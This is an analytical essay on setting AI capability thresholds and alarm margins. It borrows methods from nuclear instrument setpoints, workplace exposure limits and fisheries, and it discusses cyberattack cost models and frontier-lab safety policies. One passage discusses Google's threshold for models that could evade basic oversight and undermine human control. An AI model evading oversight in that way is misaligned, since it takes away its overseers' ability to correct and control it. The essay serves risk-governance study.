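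Deriving a limit is easier for nuclear power than for AI for two reasons. Core damage and large early release are already expressed as frequencies, but an AI test produces a score, so an AI risk model needs an extra step to convert skill into a rate of attacks. The NRC also left sabotage out of its trial goals in 1983, and ONR similarly keeps security out of its numerical framework, but a risk model for cyberattacks has to include deliberate attackers.

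### Estimating the effect on cyberattacks

Google DeepMind takes the additional step by looking at cost. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on infrastructure, and worms. The company divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions inside the system. It then reviewed each case with one or two experts, who estimated what each phase had cost and what share of it AI could foreseeably automate.

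The calculation behind this is simple. If phase i costs c_i and AI can automate a share a_i of it, the attack costs

C = Σ c_i × (1 − a_i)

plus whatever the AI itself costs to run. Take an attack that costs $1 million, of which $400,000 goes on reconnaissance and writing the malicious software (again, invented figures). If AI could do half of that work, the attack would cost about $800,000. If AI could do all of it, the attack would still cost $600,000, because people would have to carry out the other phases. The breakdown therefore shows testers where to look. A skill matters most if it would automate an expensive phase, and Google built its hacking test around skills of this kind, such as developing tools and staying hidden.

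The cost model does not produce a probability. A 20 percent fall in the price of an attack might lead to slightly more attacks or many more, depending on how many groups could not previously afford one. Intelligence services that could already afford attacks may not change their behaviour. Google's threshold is the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the account of the cost study does not specify how far costs would have to fall to have this effect. The company uses the study to interpret test results, and cybersecurity experts then decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The sample is also biased, because the most damaging past attacks are ones people managed without much AI, and it leaves out attacks that were too laborious to attempt.

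*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses AI test scores to estimate the expected financial loss per year. Its risk models are Bayesian networks, sets of linked uncertain quantities in which the value of one changes the probabilities of the next. The test scores change the estimates for the different parts of an attack, which in turn change the expected loss. The paper compares a case in which attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI available at the time of writing with one in which their AI gets top marks on every indicator in the risk model. Because the starting figures and the experts' estimates are uncertain, the network samples each from a range of values and produces a spread of outcomes.

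The network also reduces the error that comes from multiplying the chances of each step as if the steps were independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 1 in 2 chance of success. If the steps are independent, both succeed 1 time in 4. But a model that is good at the first step is probably good at the second as well, so the true figure is closer to 1 in 2. In the network, both steps depend on the same test scores, which captures at least part of this connection. Ignoring it would make the risk look too low and set the limit too high.

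An analyst could use such a network to find a limit by trying scores between the two cases until the expected loss reached a tolerable level. The invented goal, however, requires the probability of losses above $1 billion, which can't be read from the expected loss. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion attack, which is all the goal allows for all models together, or $10 million of petty fraud every year and no chance of a large attack. Estimates of the probability of such large losses depend heavily on assumptions about rare events.

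### Thresholds set without an estimate

Google did not attempt a calculation for AI that does AI research, because it considers the ways such AI might lead to harm too abstract, uncertain and novel to model quantitatively. These include progress too fast for institutions to keep up with and a concentration of economic power. Google says it set the thresholds "in a holistic sense" at levels that indicate a need for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

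This threshold is clear enough that two people might agree on whether a model has reached it, but an outsider cannot tell how much risk it allows. A model that could automate half of such a team's work might already pose an intolerable danger or still pose a negligible one, and Google's reasoning gives no way to determine which. The cyber threshold is at least based on estimates for each phase, which a critic can dispute separately.

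European rules allow both approaches. Developers of general-purpose AI can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to define tiers of risk for the severe risks they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add estimates of risk but do not have to. They must leave a safety margin and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Including an unreached tier is useful because developers must describe the next danger before their model gets there. However, a developer could meet all of these conditions without stating a probability of harm, so the Code does not ensure that the measurable threshold is derived from a tolerable level of risk.

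### From test scores to physical harm

The risk from biological weapons is hard to capture in any risk model because attackers need more than knowledge. Google treats the information in its multiple-choice biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It calls the gap between test results and real-world risk an open question, particularly where laboratory work depends on hands-on skills. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them.

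A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether language models help novices complete a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Some of the 153 participants could use language models, while the others had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2 percent finished the sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. If a regulator had set a limit by assuming that a model's biology score translates directly into successful laboratory work by beginners, this result would suggest that the limit was too low.

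The trial cannot support much more than that. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished in the language-model group and five in the internet group. With numbers this small, a 95 percent confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to almost three times that rate. So the language models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. They also dated from mid-2025, and later models may help more. The participants were beginners, but a risk model also has to cover people with some training, the group Google's testers thought might benefit.

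A laboratory trial is more valuable for a risk model than another knowledge test, because it measures a step that analysts would otherwise have to guess. Google has drawn on preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial that included an earlier Gemini model. Trials are slow, though, and developers may already have replaced the models tested.

### How much an estimate should decide

For these reasons, the risk model probably has a large error. In the invented example, if the true risk is ten times the estimate at every score, a model that scores 50 adds a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, so the limit should be 50 instead of 70. If the true risk is a tenth of the estimate, the limit should be 90. An analyst who trusts the risk model only to within a factor of ten can say little more than that the limit lies between 50 and 90.

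The two errors have very different consequences. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, a model that scores exactly 70 adds a yearly risk of 1 in 100. That model alone would use up the entire system-wide goal while appearing to comply.

The size of the shift depends on how steeply risk rises with the score. If risk rises tenfold every k points, an error by a factor of e moves the limit by k × log10(e) points. For example, if risk rose tenfold every 5 points, a tenfold error would move the limit by only 5 points. This is a reason to prefer tests of skills that attackers lack, since risk should rise sharply once a model supplies them.

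Koessler and her co-authors advise that risk estimates should inform both capability thresholds and decisions about a model, but should not determine either. They say expert judgement and established principles of safe design should also influence where the threshold goes. They worry that a developer could exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall result.

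The first part of this advice is sound. With a possible range from 50 to 90, the risk model alone can't justify banning a model that scores 71 while allowing one that scores 69. The NRC reached a similar conclusion about its own figures, even though it had far better data.

But expert judgement does not avoid the error. Experts who set the threshold at 75 because it feels right also accept a risk, which is about 1 in 560 according to the invented risk model, almost twice the model's share. They may have good reasons to distrust that estimate, but it is still useful because they have to state those reasons, which others can then check.

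The advice is weaker where it lets a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too high. Koessler and her co-authors would allow this if the capabilities bring large benefits or if the company has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable. Almost any estimate of AI risk is currently unreliable, so a company could nearly always use the second exception. An estimate that might be ten times too high might also just as easily be ten times too low.

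The NRC's experience suggests a better version of the rule. When the analysis showed that the guideline for large releases did not fit the goals, NRC staff changed course, but they needed the commission's approval to do so. An AI developer could be free to lower a threshold when an estimate comes out worse than expected, but need a regulator's agreement to keep one that the estimate contradicts.

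### When a score loses its meaning

Even a well-derived limit works only while the test score reflects the danger, and it stops doing so once models solve nearly all of the test. The hacking test Google used for Gemini 3 Pro had 12 hard challenges. Earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, so even a much more dangerous model could solve only one more.

Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each of which simulates a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, which Google took as confirmation that the model remained below its critical level. That conclusion is reasonable, but the model could improve with little change in either score, because the old test can barely register further progress and the model had yet to solve any of the new challenges. Zero out of 13 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because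 a model with a 1 in 5 chance of solving each challenge would still fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time, assuming the challenges were independent.

Replacing a test means working out the limit again, because a score of 70 on the old test has no fixed equivalent on the new one. Analysts could link the two by running both on the same models and comparing the results, but this works only where models score in the middle of both. A model that scores 11 out of 12 on one test and 0 out of 13 on the other gives almost no information about which scores correspond. It would be better to introduce the harder test while the old one still separates models. A test is also too easy to set a limit on if the estimated risk of a model with full marks is still tolerable.

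Scores can also change without any change in the model, because people can spend more computing on using it. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeded. If each attempt has an independent chance q of success, the chance of solving the challenge in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

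If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent with 10 attempts and 87 percent with 200. The same model can therefore look almost incapable or highly capable, depending on how many attempts the tester is willing to pay for.

Training compute stays the same however long people run the finished model, so a limit based on it would become too lenient as users learned to get more out of each model. A test score does reflect longer use, but only up to the budget that the testers allowed. If a model scores 60 with 10 attempts per exercise and 70 with 200, the first score puts it well below the limit in the invented example and the second puts it exactly at the limit. Which score counts depends on how many attempts an attacker could afford, and on whether the attacker would notice which one had worked. In a test, a program checks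 every answer. A real attacker may have no such check, and 199 failures might alert the victim. The risk model therefore has to specify a budget, and testers have to use the same one. As computing becomes cheaper, a given attacker can afford more attempts, and a limit derived for 10 attempts no longer reflects what that attacker can do.

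## Setting the alarm below the limit

In the invented example, the limit for each of ten models is a score of 70 on the hacking test. Suppose a regulator also set the alarm at 70, and a model already in use scored 69, so nobody had to do anything. If the testers had missed 3 points of the model's ability, and the developer kept improving it by 1 point a month, its real level would be 75 by the next test, three months later. The alarm would then go off, but the developer would need another two months to put safeguards in place. By then the model would be at 77, where the risk model gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 450, more than twice the model's share.

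### What the margin has to cover

Under-elicitation lowers scores, and testers rarely overstate an ability unless the model has seen the answers. The model's abilities also keep growing between tests and while the developer prepares safeguards.

Random error can make a score too high or too low. If the same team runs the same test twice, the scores will differ, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the exercises are only a sample of what an attacker might try. Since nobody knows the exact error, an analyst can't subtract it and can only decide how large an underestimate of the risk the alarm should allow for.

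This gives a formula in which the known allowances come off the limit in full and the random error comes off as a multiple of its standard deviation:

alarm = limit − u − g × (T + P) − z × σ

Here u is the allowance for under-elicitation, g is the growth in points per month, T is the number of months between tests and P is the number of months needed to prepare. The standard deviation of the random error is σ, and z sets how much random error the margin covers. With z = 1.645, a normally distributed error exceeds the amount covered 5 percent of the time.

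The invented example uses an allowance of 3 points for under-elicitation, growth of 1 point a month, a test every 3 months, 2 months of preparation and a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Part of the margin | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | | 70 |
| Under-elicitation | 3 | 67 |
| Growth before the next test | 3 | 64 |
| Growth during preparation | 2 | 62 |
| Random error (1.645 × 4) | 6.6 | 55.4 |

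The alarm therefore sits at about 55. Suppose a model's true score is 65 and it will reach the limit in five months. This test has to catch it, because only two months would remain by the next one. Under-elicitation lowers its average score to 62, and the alarm misses it only if chance pushes the score below 55.4, which happens 5 percent of the time. The share of passing models that are dangerous is a different figure, because it also depends on how many models are near the limit.

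At a score of 55, the estimated risk is about 1 in 5,600 a year, less than a fifth of the risk the model is allowed to add. Many alarms will therefore be for models that never become dangerous, and the burden of those alarms may be a reason to move the alarm threshold.

Better testing shrinks the margin. If testers average four independent runs, the standard deviation falls from 4 points to 2, and the alarm can rise to almost 59. But repeating the test doesn't fix under-elicitation, because four runs with the same poor tools all miss the same abilities.

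### Trip settings in nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor has instruments that shut it down or start a safety system when a pressure, temperature or other quantity passes a set value. US regulations require a value that lets automatic action correct the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit, according to the NRC's guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). The guide endorses an industry standard for calculating these values.

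Engineers set the trigger for protective action below the safety limit, because conditions may keep getting worse after the action starts. They first work out an "analytical limit", the latest point at which action can start and still keep the plant within the safety limit. They then set the instrument below that point, by enough to cover measurement error. In the invented example, the counterpart of the analytical limit is 68, because a developer that starts work on safeguards at 68 finishes as the model reaches 70.

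An earlier draft of the guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), explains why the distance left between the alarm and the limit for measurement error has to be statistical. Technicians choose the setting as a fixed number, but the value at which the instrument actually trips is random, and nobody can know it exactly, even while measuring it. The draft never became an official staff position, but the distinction applies equally to a test score. A regulator can set the alarm at 55 without knowing the true ability of the model that triggers it.

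The 2021 guide allows different kinds of error to be treated differently. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 and 4 units then count as 5 units rather than 7. Dependent or non-random errors may simply be added, and so may the totals for random and non-random error. The AI alarm formula follows the same pattern. It subtracts directly for under-elicitation and growth and uses a statistical term for the rest.

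Treating drift as random when it always goes the same way can halve the allowance for it. The guide describes an instrument that runs for 24 months between calibrations. Its maker expects the readings to drift by up to 0.25 percent of the instrument's range every six months. If the drift always goes the same way, it can add up to 1 percent over the four periods. If each period's drift is random and independent, the square-root method gives 0.5 percent. The NRC and the industry have debated which calculation is right. The choice is easier for growth in AI capability. Developers try to improve their models in every period, so the allowance should rise in proportion to time.

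The standard also requires the allowance for a random error to cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence, so engineers with a small sample need a larger allowance. The multiplier 1.645 assumes that the standard deviation is known. If testers have estimated it from only ten runs, statistical tables give a one-sided multiplier of about 2.9. In the invented example, that would raise the allowance from 6.6 points to 11.6 and lower the alarm to about 50. Where engineers have too little data even for this, they must set a bounding figure and document their reasons for it.

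AI regulators could adopt that last rule immediately, since it requires only an explicit figure that others can challenge, and no data. The rest of the method is harder to apply to AI. A technician can check a pressure gauge against a known pressure, but nobody has a reference model whose hacking ability is known. Instruments also drift slowly, and their makers publish a figure for the drift, whereas an AI developer may not know how much its next training run will add to a model's abilities.

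### Half the exposure limit at work

In the 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had exposure limits for about 400 toxic chemicals in workplace air, and it proposed an alarm, called the "action level", at half of each limit. Under the proposed rule for the solvent 2-butanone, an employer that measured a worker's exposure between the action level and the limit would have to measure it again at least every two months. If the exposure was above the limit, the employer would have to measure it monthly, reduce it and tell the worker in writing within five days. The employer could stop measuring after two results below the action level, taken at least a week apart.

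*Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual* (Leidel, Busch and Lynch, 1977) explains why the alarm had to be set below the limit. An employer measures exposure on one day and draws conclusions about all the others. Exposure varies from day to day, so a result under the limit may mean only that exposure was low that day. The manual compares declaring the worker safe on that basis to accepting a factory's entire output after testing one product. It recommends that employers aim for 95 percent confidence that exposure exceeds the limit on no more than 5 percent of days.

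The derivation is in Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975), in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*. Daily exposures roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. Their spread is a factor, the geometric standard deviation (GSD). With a GSD of 2, about two-thirds of days fall between half and twice the typical exposure. If the small error in the measurement itself is left out, the calculation reduces to

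action level = limit / GSD^(2 × 1.645)

The factor 1.645 appears twice because the employer has to allow both for the chance that the measured day was unusually good and for the unmeasured days that will be unusually bad. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so this is the same kind of margin as in the AI example, where every 20 points represent a tenfold change in risk.

With a GSD of 1.22 and a 10 percent measurement error, the full calculation gives almost exactly half the limit. But Leidel and colleagues thought that very few workplaces were as steady as that. They calculated what a single reading at half the limit would mean in more variable ones, and their formula also gives the action level that each would need:

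| Day-to-day variation (GSD) | Chance that at least 5 percent of days exceed the limit | Action level needed, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 5 percent | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 17 percent | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 47 percent | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 72 percent | 0.10 |

For a GSD of 2.0, the 1975 report gives a slightly higher action level, 0.115 of the limit. Either way, an action level of one half the limit meets the 95 percent target only in workplaces where exposure is unusually steady. The report considered setting a separate action level for each worker, but employers would have needed many measurements to learn how much each worker's exposure varied. It judged this an unreasonable burden and settled on one half as a practical compromise.

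A regulator should therefore be wary of using "half the limit" for AI, because the fraction has no general justification and came from one optimistic assumption about variation. In the example, where the limit is a score of 70, an alarm at half that score, 35, would be far too low. An alarm at half the tolerable risk, which corresponds to a score of 64, would be too high.

In the workplace calculation, almost all of the risk came from variation between days, so better air sampling would hardly have changed the action level. With no measurement error, the result for the steadiest workplaces would have been 0.52 instead of 0.50. For an AI model, the unmeasured days correspond to everything that people other than the tester will do with it. A tester can reduce the error in a score to almost nothing and still know little about what a determined attacker with better tools could achieve.

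The calculation also assumes that conditions stay stable. The 1975 report warns that exposures may rise if a plant closes its windows in winter, its ventilation fails or its production process changes, and that the action level does not account for this. An AI alarm has to account for change over time, because developers are paid to improve their systems.

### The precautionary level for fish stocks

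Fisheries scientists use a simpler version of the same calculation. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic, defines a limit for many stocks, the weight of spawning fish below which the stock may fail to replace itself. Here the danger lies in low values, so the alarm sits above the limit:

precautionary level = limit × e^(1.645 × σ)

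Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the latest stock estimate. When an assessment gives no usable figure, ICES uses a default of 0.2, which puts the precautionary level at about 1.4 times the limit. For a stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes, the alarm would be at about 139,000 tonnes. If the estimate equals the precautionary level, there is about a 5 percent chance that the true stock is below the limit.

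This margin covers only error in the estimate. It does not allow for the stock shrinking further before the next assessment, or for the time a cut in catches takes to work. ICES deals with those separately, by forecasting the stock under different catches. Fisheries scientists can also learn how wrong their earlier estimates tended to be, which AI testers mostly cannot. As a generation of fish grows older and turns up in later catches, the scientists can revise their estimate of how many there were.

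AI developers could build a similar record by comparing each model's score before release with the best score anyone later got from it. The gap would be a direct estimate of under-elicitation. It would come too late for that model, but developers could use the measured gap for the next one instead of the invented 3 points.

### What AI rules say about the margin

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a developer's safety margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The first is the source of the risk; for example, capabilities may improve after the assessment. The second is the assessment itself, which may under-elicit the model's capabilities, and here developers can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in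 the past. The third is safeguards, which people may bypass, disable or subvert.

The first two areas match the parts of the formula, which leaves out safeguards because the limit of 70 assumes that the model has none. If a developer relies on filters that cut the risk tenfold, the limit rises to 90. But if attackers learn to get round them so often that the filters cut the risk only threefold, the true limit is about 80. The developer therefore needs an extra allowance of about 10 points for this possibility alone, and possibly 20 if attackers could steal the model and remove the filters altogether.

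The Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin, but it requires developers to produce much of what a formula would need. They must forecast growth by estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and may express the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Before releasing a model, they must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and describe the foreseeable conditions in which their case for the model would no longer hold. They must also act before proceeding if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, which amounts to an allowance for preparation time. An official with these documents could ask a developer how many points it had set aside for each part of the margin, but the Code does not require developers to break it down that way.

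Google designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before Google's next full assessment. The thresholds can draw on test results, expert judgement and other information. They focus on growth, the g × T term of the formula. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. T, the time between assessments, therefore depends on Google's releases and its judgement of them, so an outsider cannot work out how much growth the buffer should cover.

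The preparation time is uncertain too. When a model reaches an alert threshold, it prompts a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. But Google also says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the critical level, because it cannot always predict what will suit models more advanced than today's. Waiting is understandable, since safeguards designed too early may protect against the wrong attacks. But some of the two months of preparation in the example might then start only at the limit, when all of it should already be finished.

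Google says its tests for dangerous abilities have to be conservative, because other people may put much more effort into bringing out those abilities than it does. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself to speed up AI development with its models. For that risk, it may rely partly on its own experience of how much the models help. The allowance for under-elicitation should therefore differ between risks, and be larger where outsiders have more skill or motivation than the testers. The case for the exception is weaker if somebody steals a model, since the thief might be a rival developer or a state with large resources of its own.

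Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to testing a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and tools. The company also wanted a safety buffer so that a model would not cross a threshold between tests. Because the policy gave numbers for these intervals, an outsider could at least see how much growth the buffer had to cover. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold figure but extended the three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

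### How growth uses up a margin

A fixed margin covers a fixed amount of growth, so it gives less warning when growth is faster. If growth in the invented example doubles to 2 points a month, the allowance for five months rises from 5 points to 10, and the alarm must fall from about 55 to about 50. If the test and alarm stay the same, a model five months from the limit will be at 60, with an average score of 57. It will have about a 35 percent chance of scoring below 55.4 and failing to trigger the alarm, up from 5 percent.

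For an ability that grows by a constant factor, the time a margin lasts is

months = d × log2(m)

where d is the number of months in which the ability doubles and m is the factor between the alarm and the limit. If an ability doubles every four months, an alarm at half the limit gives four months' warning and an alarm at a quarter gives eight. If the doubling time shrinks to two months, both warnings are cut in half.

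Progress on real tests can also come in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved five more hacking challenges than its predecessors. If the company had tested only once per generation, an alarm set three challenges below a limit would have given no warning, because the new model would have passed the alarm and the limit at the same time.

Developers can test more often instead of lowering the alarm, and Google reserves both options for times when progress makes its buffer inadequate. With growth at 2 points a month, monthly tests of the same quality would let the alarm stay at about 54, close to where it began. Even with continuous testing, the alarm would have to allow for the 4 points of growth during the two months spent preparing safeguards, unless the developer prepared them earlier.

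Frequent tests are also likely to be worse tests. Under the EU Code, developers run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or other measures, and a full assessment at least before release. Suppose a light monthly test has a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with 4 for a thorough quarterly test. If capability grows by 1 point a month, the alarm would have to be at about 54 for the monthly test and 55 for the quarterly one. If it grows by 2 points a month, the monthly test allows the higher alarm, at about 51 instead of 50. So frequent light tests are better mainly when capability is rising quickly, and Anthropic's move to a longer interval makes sense only if the improvement in its tests outweighed the additional growth between them.

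More tests also mean more chances for a false alarm. A model with a steady average score of 50 has about a 9 percent chance of reaching 55.4 on any one test. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 31 percent with quarterly testing and 67 percent with monthly testing. When a score only narrowly crosses the threshold, it is sensible to repeat the test before doing anything expensive.

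Combining the two kinds of test is probably best. Frequent light tests would check for sudden changes, and a surprising result would bring forward the next thorough test. The EU Code similarly requires developers to broaden or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on the results of lighter tests.

### "Cannot rule out"

Some thresholds include a margin below the limit without quantifying it. Google has a "tracked capability level" for models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight. It applies when, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Tracked levels are lower than critical ones and concern significant rather than severe risks. Google must periodically assess the remaining risk from a model that reaches this tracked level, including the risk from internal use.

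The wording reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary threshold, a developer acts once testers have shown that a model is dangerous, so a weak test delays action. Here, the developer has to act unless testers can show that the model is safe. Developers then have a reason to improve their tests, because a weak one leads to earlier action. The wording also suits dangers that nobody can yet measure.

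The size of the margin depends on how confident testers must be before they say they have ruled something out. In the invented example, they could say they had ruled out a model reaching the limit before safeguards were ready if its score, plus all the allowances, stayed below 70. Requiring 95 percent confidence puts the alarm at 55. Requiring 99 percent would put it at about 53, and requiring 80 percent at about 59. Two developers could therefore both say they had ruled this out while using alarm thresholds 6 points apart.

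No test score can rule out a risk with certainty, because the test may always have missed something. Read literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model. Readers therefore have to guess how much doubt a developer will accept, and the developer can change that amount from one model to the next without rewording its policy. The EU Code has the same problem where it allows less advanced assessment methods if they can "conclusively" rule out a risk.

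The phrase is still better than a precise limit with no margin. It would be more useful if the developer also stated the confidence it requires and the test result it would have accepted. At 95 percent confidence, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 of the harder challenges rules out only success rates above about 1 in 5. Google could then explain why it considers that rate safe, or admit that the test is inconclusive.

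### Caution added at every step

One objection to margins is that everyone adds one, and although each addition looks prudent, nobody chooses the total. The people who set the goal choose a slightly lower tolerable risk, the analysts use pessimistic assumptions, and the testers round their allowances up.

The invented example shows how quickly separate safety margins add up. Suppose the 3 points for under-elicitation and the 5 points for growth are best estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the three sources of error are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of 4² + 2² + 2², or about 4.9. Multiplying by 1.645 gives an allowance of about 8 points, which moves the alarm from 55 to 54. But if separate teams each set an allowance of 1.645 standard deviations for their own figure and somebody adds them together, the alarm falls to about 49. The chance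 that it will miss a model that will just reach the limit is then about 1 in 280, although every team was aiming for 1 in 20. If the regulator had also halved the tolerable risk to be safe, the alarm would fall another 6 points, to about 43.

Society might want a very cautious alarm, but nobody can tell from the number 43 how much caution it contains, or debate whether that much is justified. Someone who later finds the alarm too sensitive may also remove the wrong part, for instance by dropping the allowance for growth when the excess caution came from the goal.

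The reply is to keep uncertainty in the estimates and apply the margin once. Each team would pass on a best estimate and a spread, without rounding either towards safety. One person would then combine them and choose the multiplier that sets the whole margin. ONR's preference for realistic estimates follows the same reasoning.

Reactor instruments provide another argument for this. The NRC's 2014 draft says engineers should overestimate errors when they set a trip value, but underestimate them when they check whether an instrument has changed more than expected. An inflated figure for normal drift would hide a fault. If AI testers overstate their random error to get a lower alarm, and use the same figure to judge whether capability has changed, they will dismiss a real jump as noise.

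Applying the margin once also has weaknesses. It relies on an honest estimate of the spread, and people tend to be too confident about quantities they have never been able to check. The errors may also be related, in which case the square-root method understates the combined error. For example, a team that does not understand how attackers work may underestimate both how well attackers will elicit a model's capabilities and how fast their tools will improve. Under the nuclear standard, dependent errors are added in full, and an AI regulator could do the same when several estimates come from the same people or rest on the same assumptions.

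The alarm at 55 also allows only for error in the test, and not for the largest uncertainty, which is whether the risk model behind the limit of 70 is right. Suppose the analysts believe there is a 5 percent chance that the true risk is more than ten times their estimate. A tenfold error corresponds to 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 12. Combined with the test's 4 points, this would put the alarm at about 41. Even a perfect test would only raise it to about 42, so better measurement would make almost no difference, as with air sampling in the workplace.

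A regulator could allow for error in the risk model when it sets either the limit or the alarm, but not both. The limit is the better place, because the error affects whether an AI model is safe to release at all. Lowering the alarm would only give people more time before they reached a limit that was too high.

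## Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

In the invented example, the alarm at 55 has a 5 percent chance of missing a model that will only just reach the limit. That 5 percent is a convention, and a regulator could equally have picked 1 or 20 percent. The choice should depend on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a false alarm.

### What a false alarm costs

Testers who spend a month investigating a false alarm about a harmless model can't spend that month on a dangerous one. If the developer holds the model back in the meantime, users wait for its benefits. Some of those benefits may be protective, since a model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. People who have responded to several false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously.

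Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, separate some of these costs in a model of alarms for business processes. One case is the Dutch unemployment benefits agency, which loses money when people find a job and don't report it. Every check takes staff time, whether or not the suspicion is right. The model adds a cost for needless interventions, such as losing a customer. Later interventions achieve less, because the agency rarely recovers money it has already paid out.

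AI alarms involve much the same tradeoff. An investigation costs about the same for every model, but delaying a release is a pure loss only if the model turns out to be harmless. Safeguards added after attackers have started using a model prevent only part of the harm.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters compare the two errors with the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, introduces as a way of using probabilities to make yes-or-no decisions. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of danger. Someone who acts pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't act loses p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, so the rule is

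act when p > C / L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking once the forecast probability of the loss exceeds 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, nine out of ten precautions are unnecessary, but the ten together cost no more than the one loss they prevent.

In the invented example, suppose a missed model would spend a year at the limit without safeguards, and an attack above the $1 billion line would cost $20 billion on average. A 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack gives an expected harm of $20 million. If responding to an alarm costs $1 million, C / L is 5 percent.

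The next step is to find the score at which the probability of danger is 5 percent. For a model that scores 55.4, the allowances for under-elicitation and growth bring the estimate to 63.4. There is a 5 percent chance that random error hides the remaining 6.6 points. A ratio of 5 percent therefore gives the alarm at 55 already found, and other ratios move it:

| Cost of responding | C / L | Alarm | Chance that a model with an average score of 50 triggers it |
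|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 20 percent | 59 | 1.5 percent |
| $1 million | 5 percent | 55 | 9 percent |
| $200,000 | 1 percent | 53 | 25 percent |

A twentyfold difference in cost moves the alarm threshold by only 6 points. A fourfold error in the regulator's cost estimate moves it by about 3 points, which is less than one standard deviation of the test. Rough figures for C and L are therefore enough to set the threshold, though their accuracy matters more for the number of false alarms, which rises steeply in the last column.

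The rule assumes that p is accurate, that acting costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and that acting prevents the whole loss L. It treats a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, so a society that particularly dislikes disasters has to enter a larger L. It also assumes that a false alarm doesn't affect how people respond to the next alarm.

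The costs that Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues list make it possible to relax two of these assumptions. Let c be the cost of responding, w the additional cost of having responded needlessly, e the share of the loss that the response prevents, and L the whole loss. Acting then costs c + (1 − p) × w + p × (1 − e) × L on average, compared with p × L for doing nothing, and the rule becomes

act when p > (c + w) / (e × L + w)

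With c and w at $1 million each, L at $20 million and a fully effective response, the threshold is 9.5 percent instead of 5. If the response prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 18 percent. This higher threshold applies only to that response, so weak safeguards don't justify more complacency. If filters prevent only half the harm, the developer should also work out the threshold for a stronger response, such as withholding the model.

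### When dangers are rare

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose a regulator checks 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The test detects 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On average it gives 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 32 percent of alarms are true.

The test therefore has a false positive rate of 10 percent, but the people who answer its alarms will find that 68 percent of those alarms are false. Both figures are correct, so a critic or a defender of the test can cite whichever figure supports their case.

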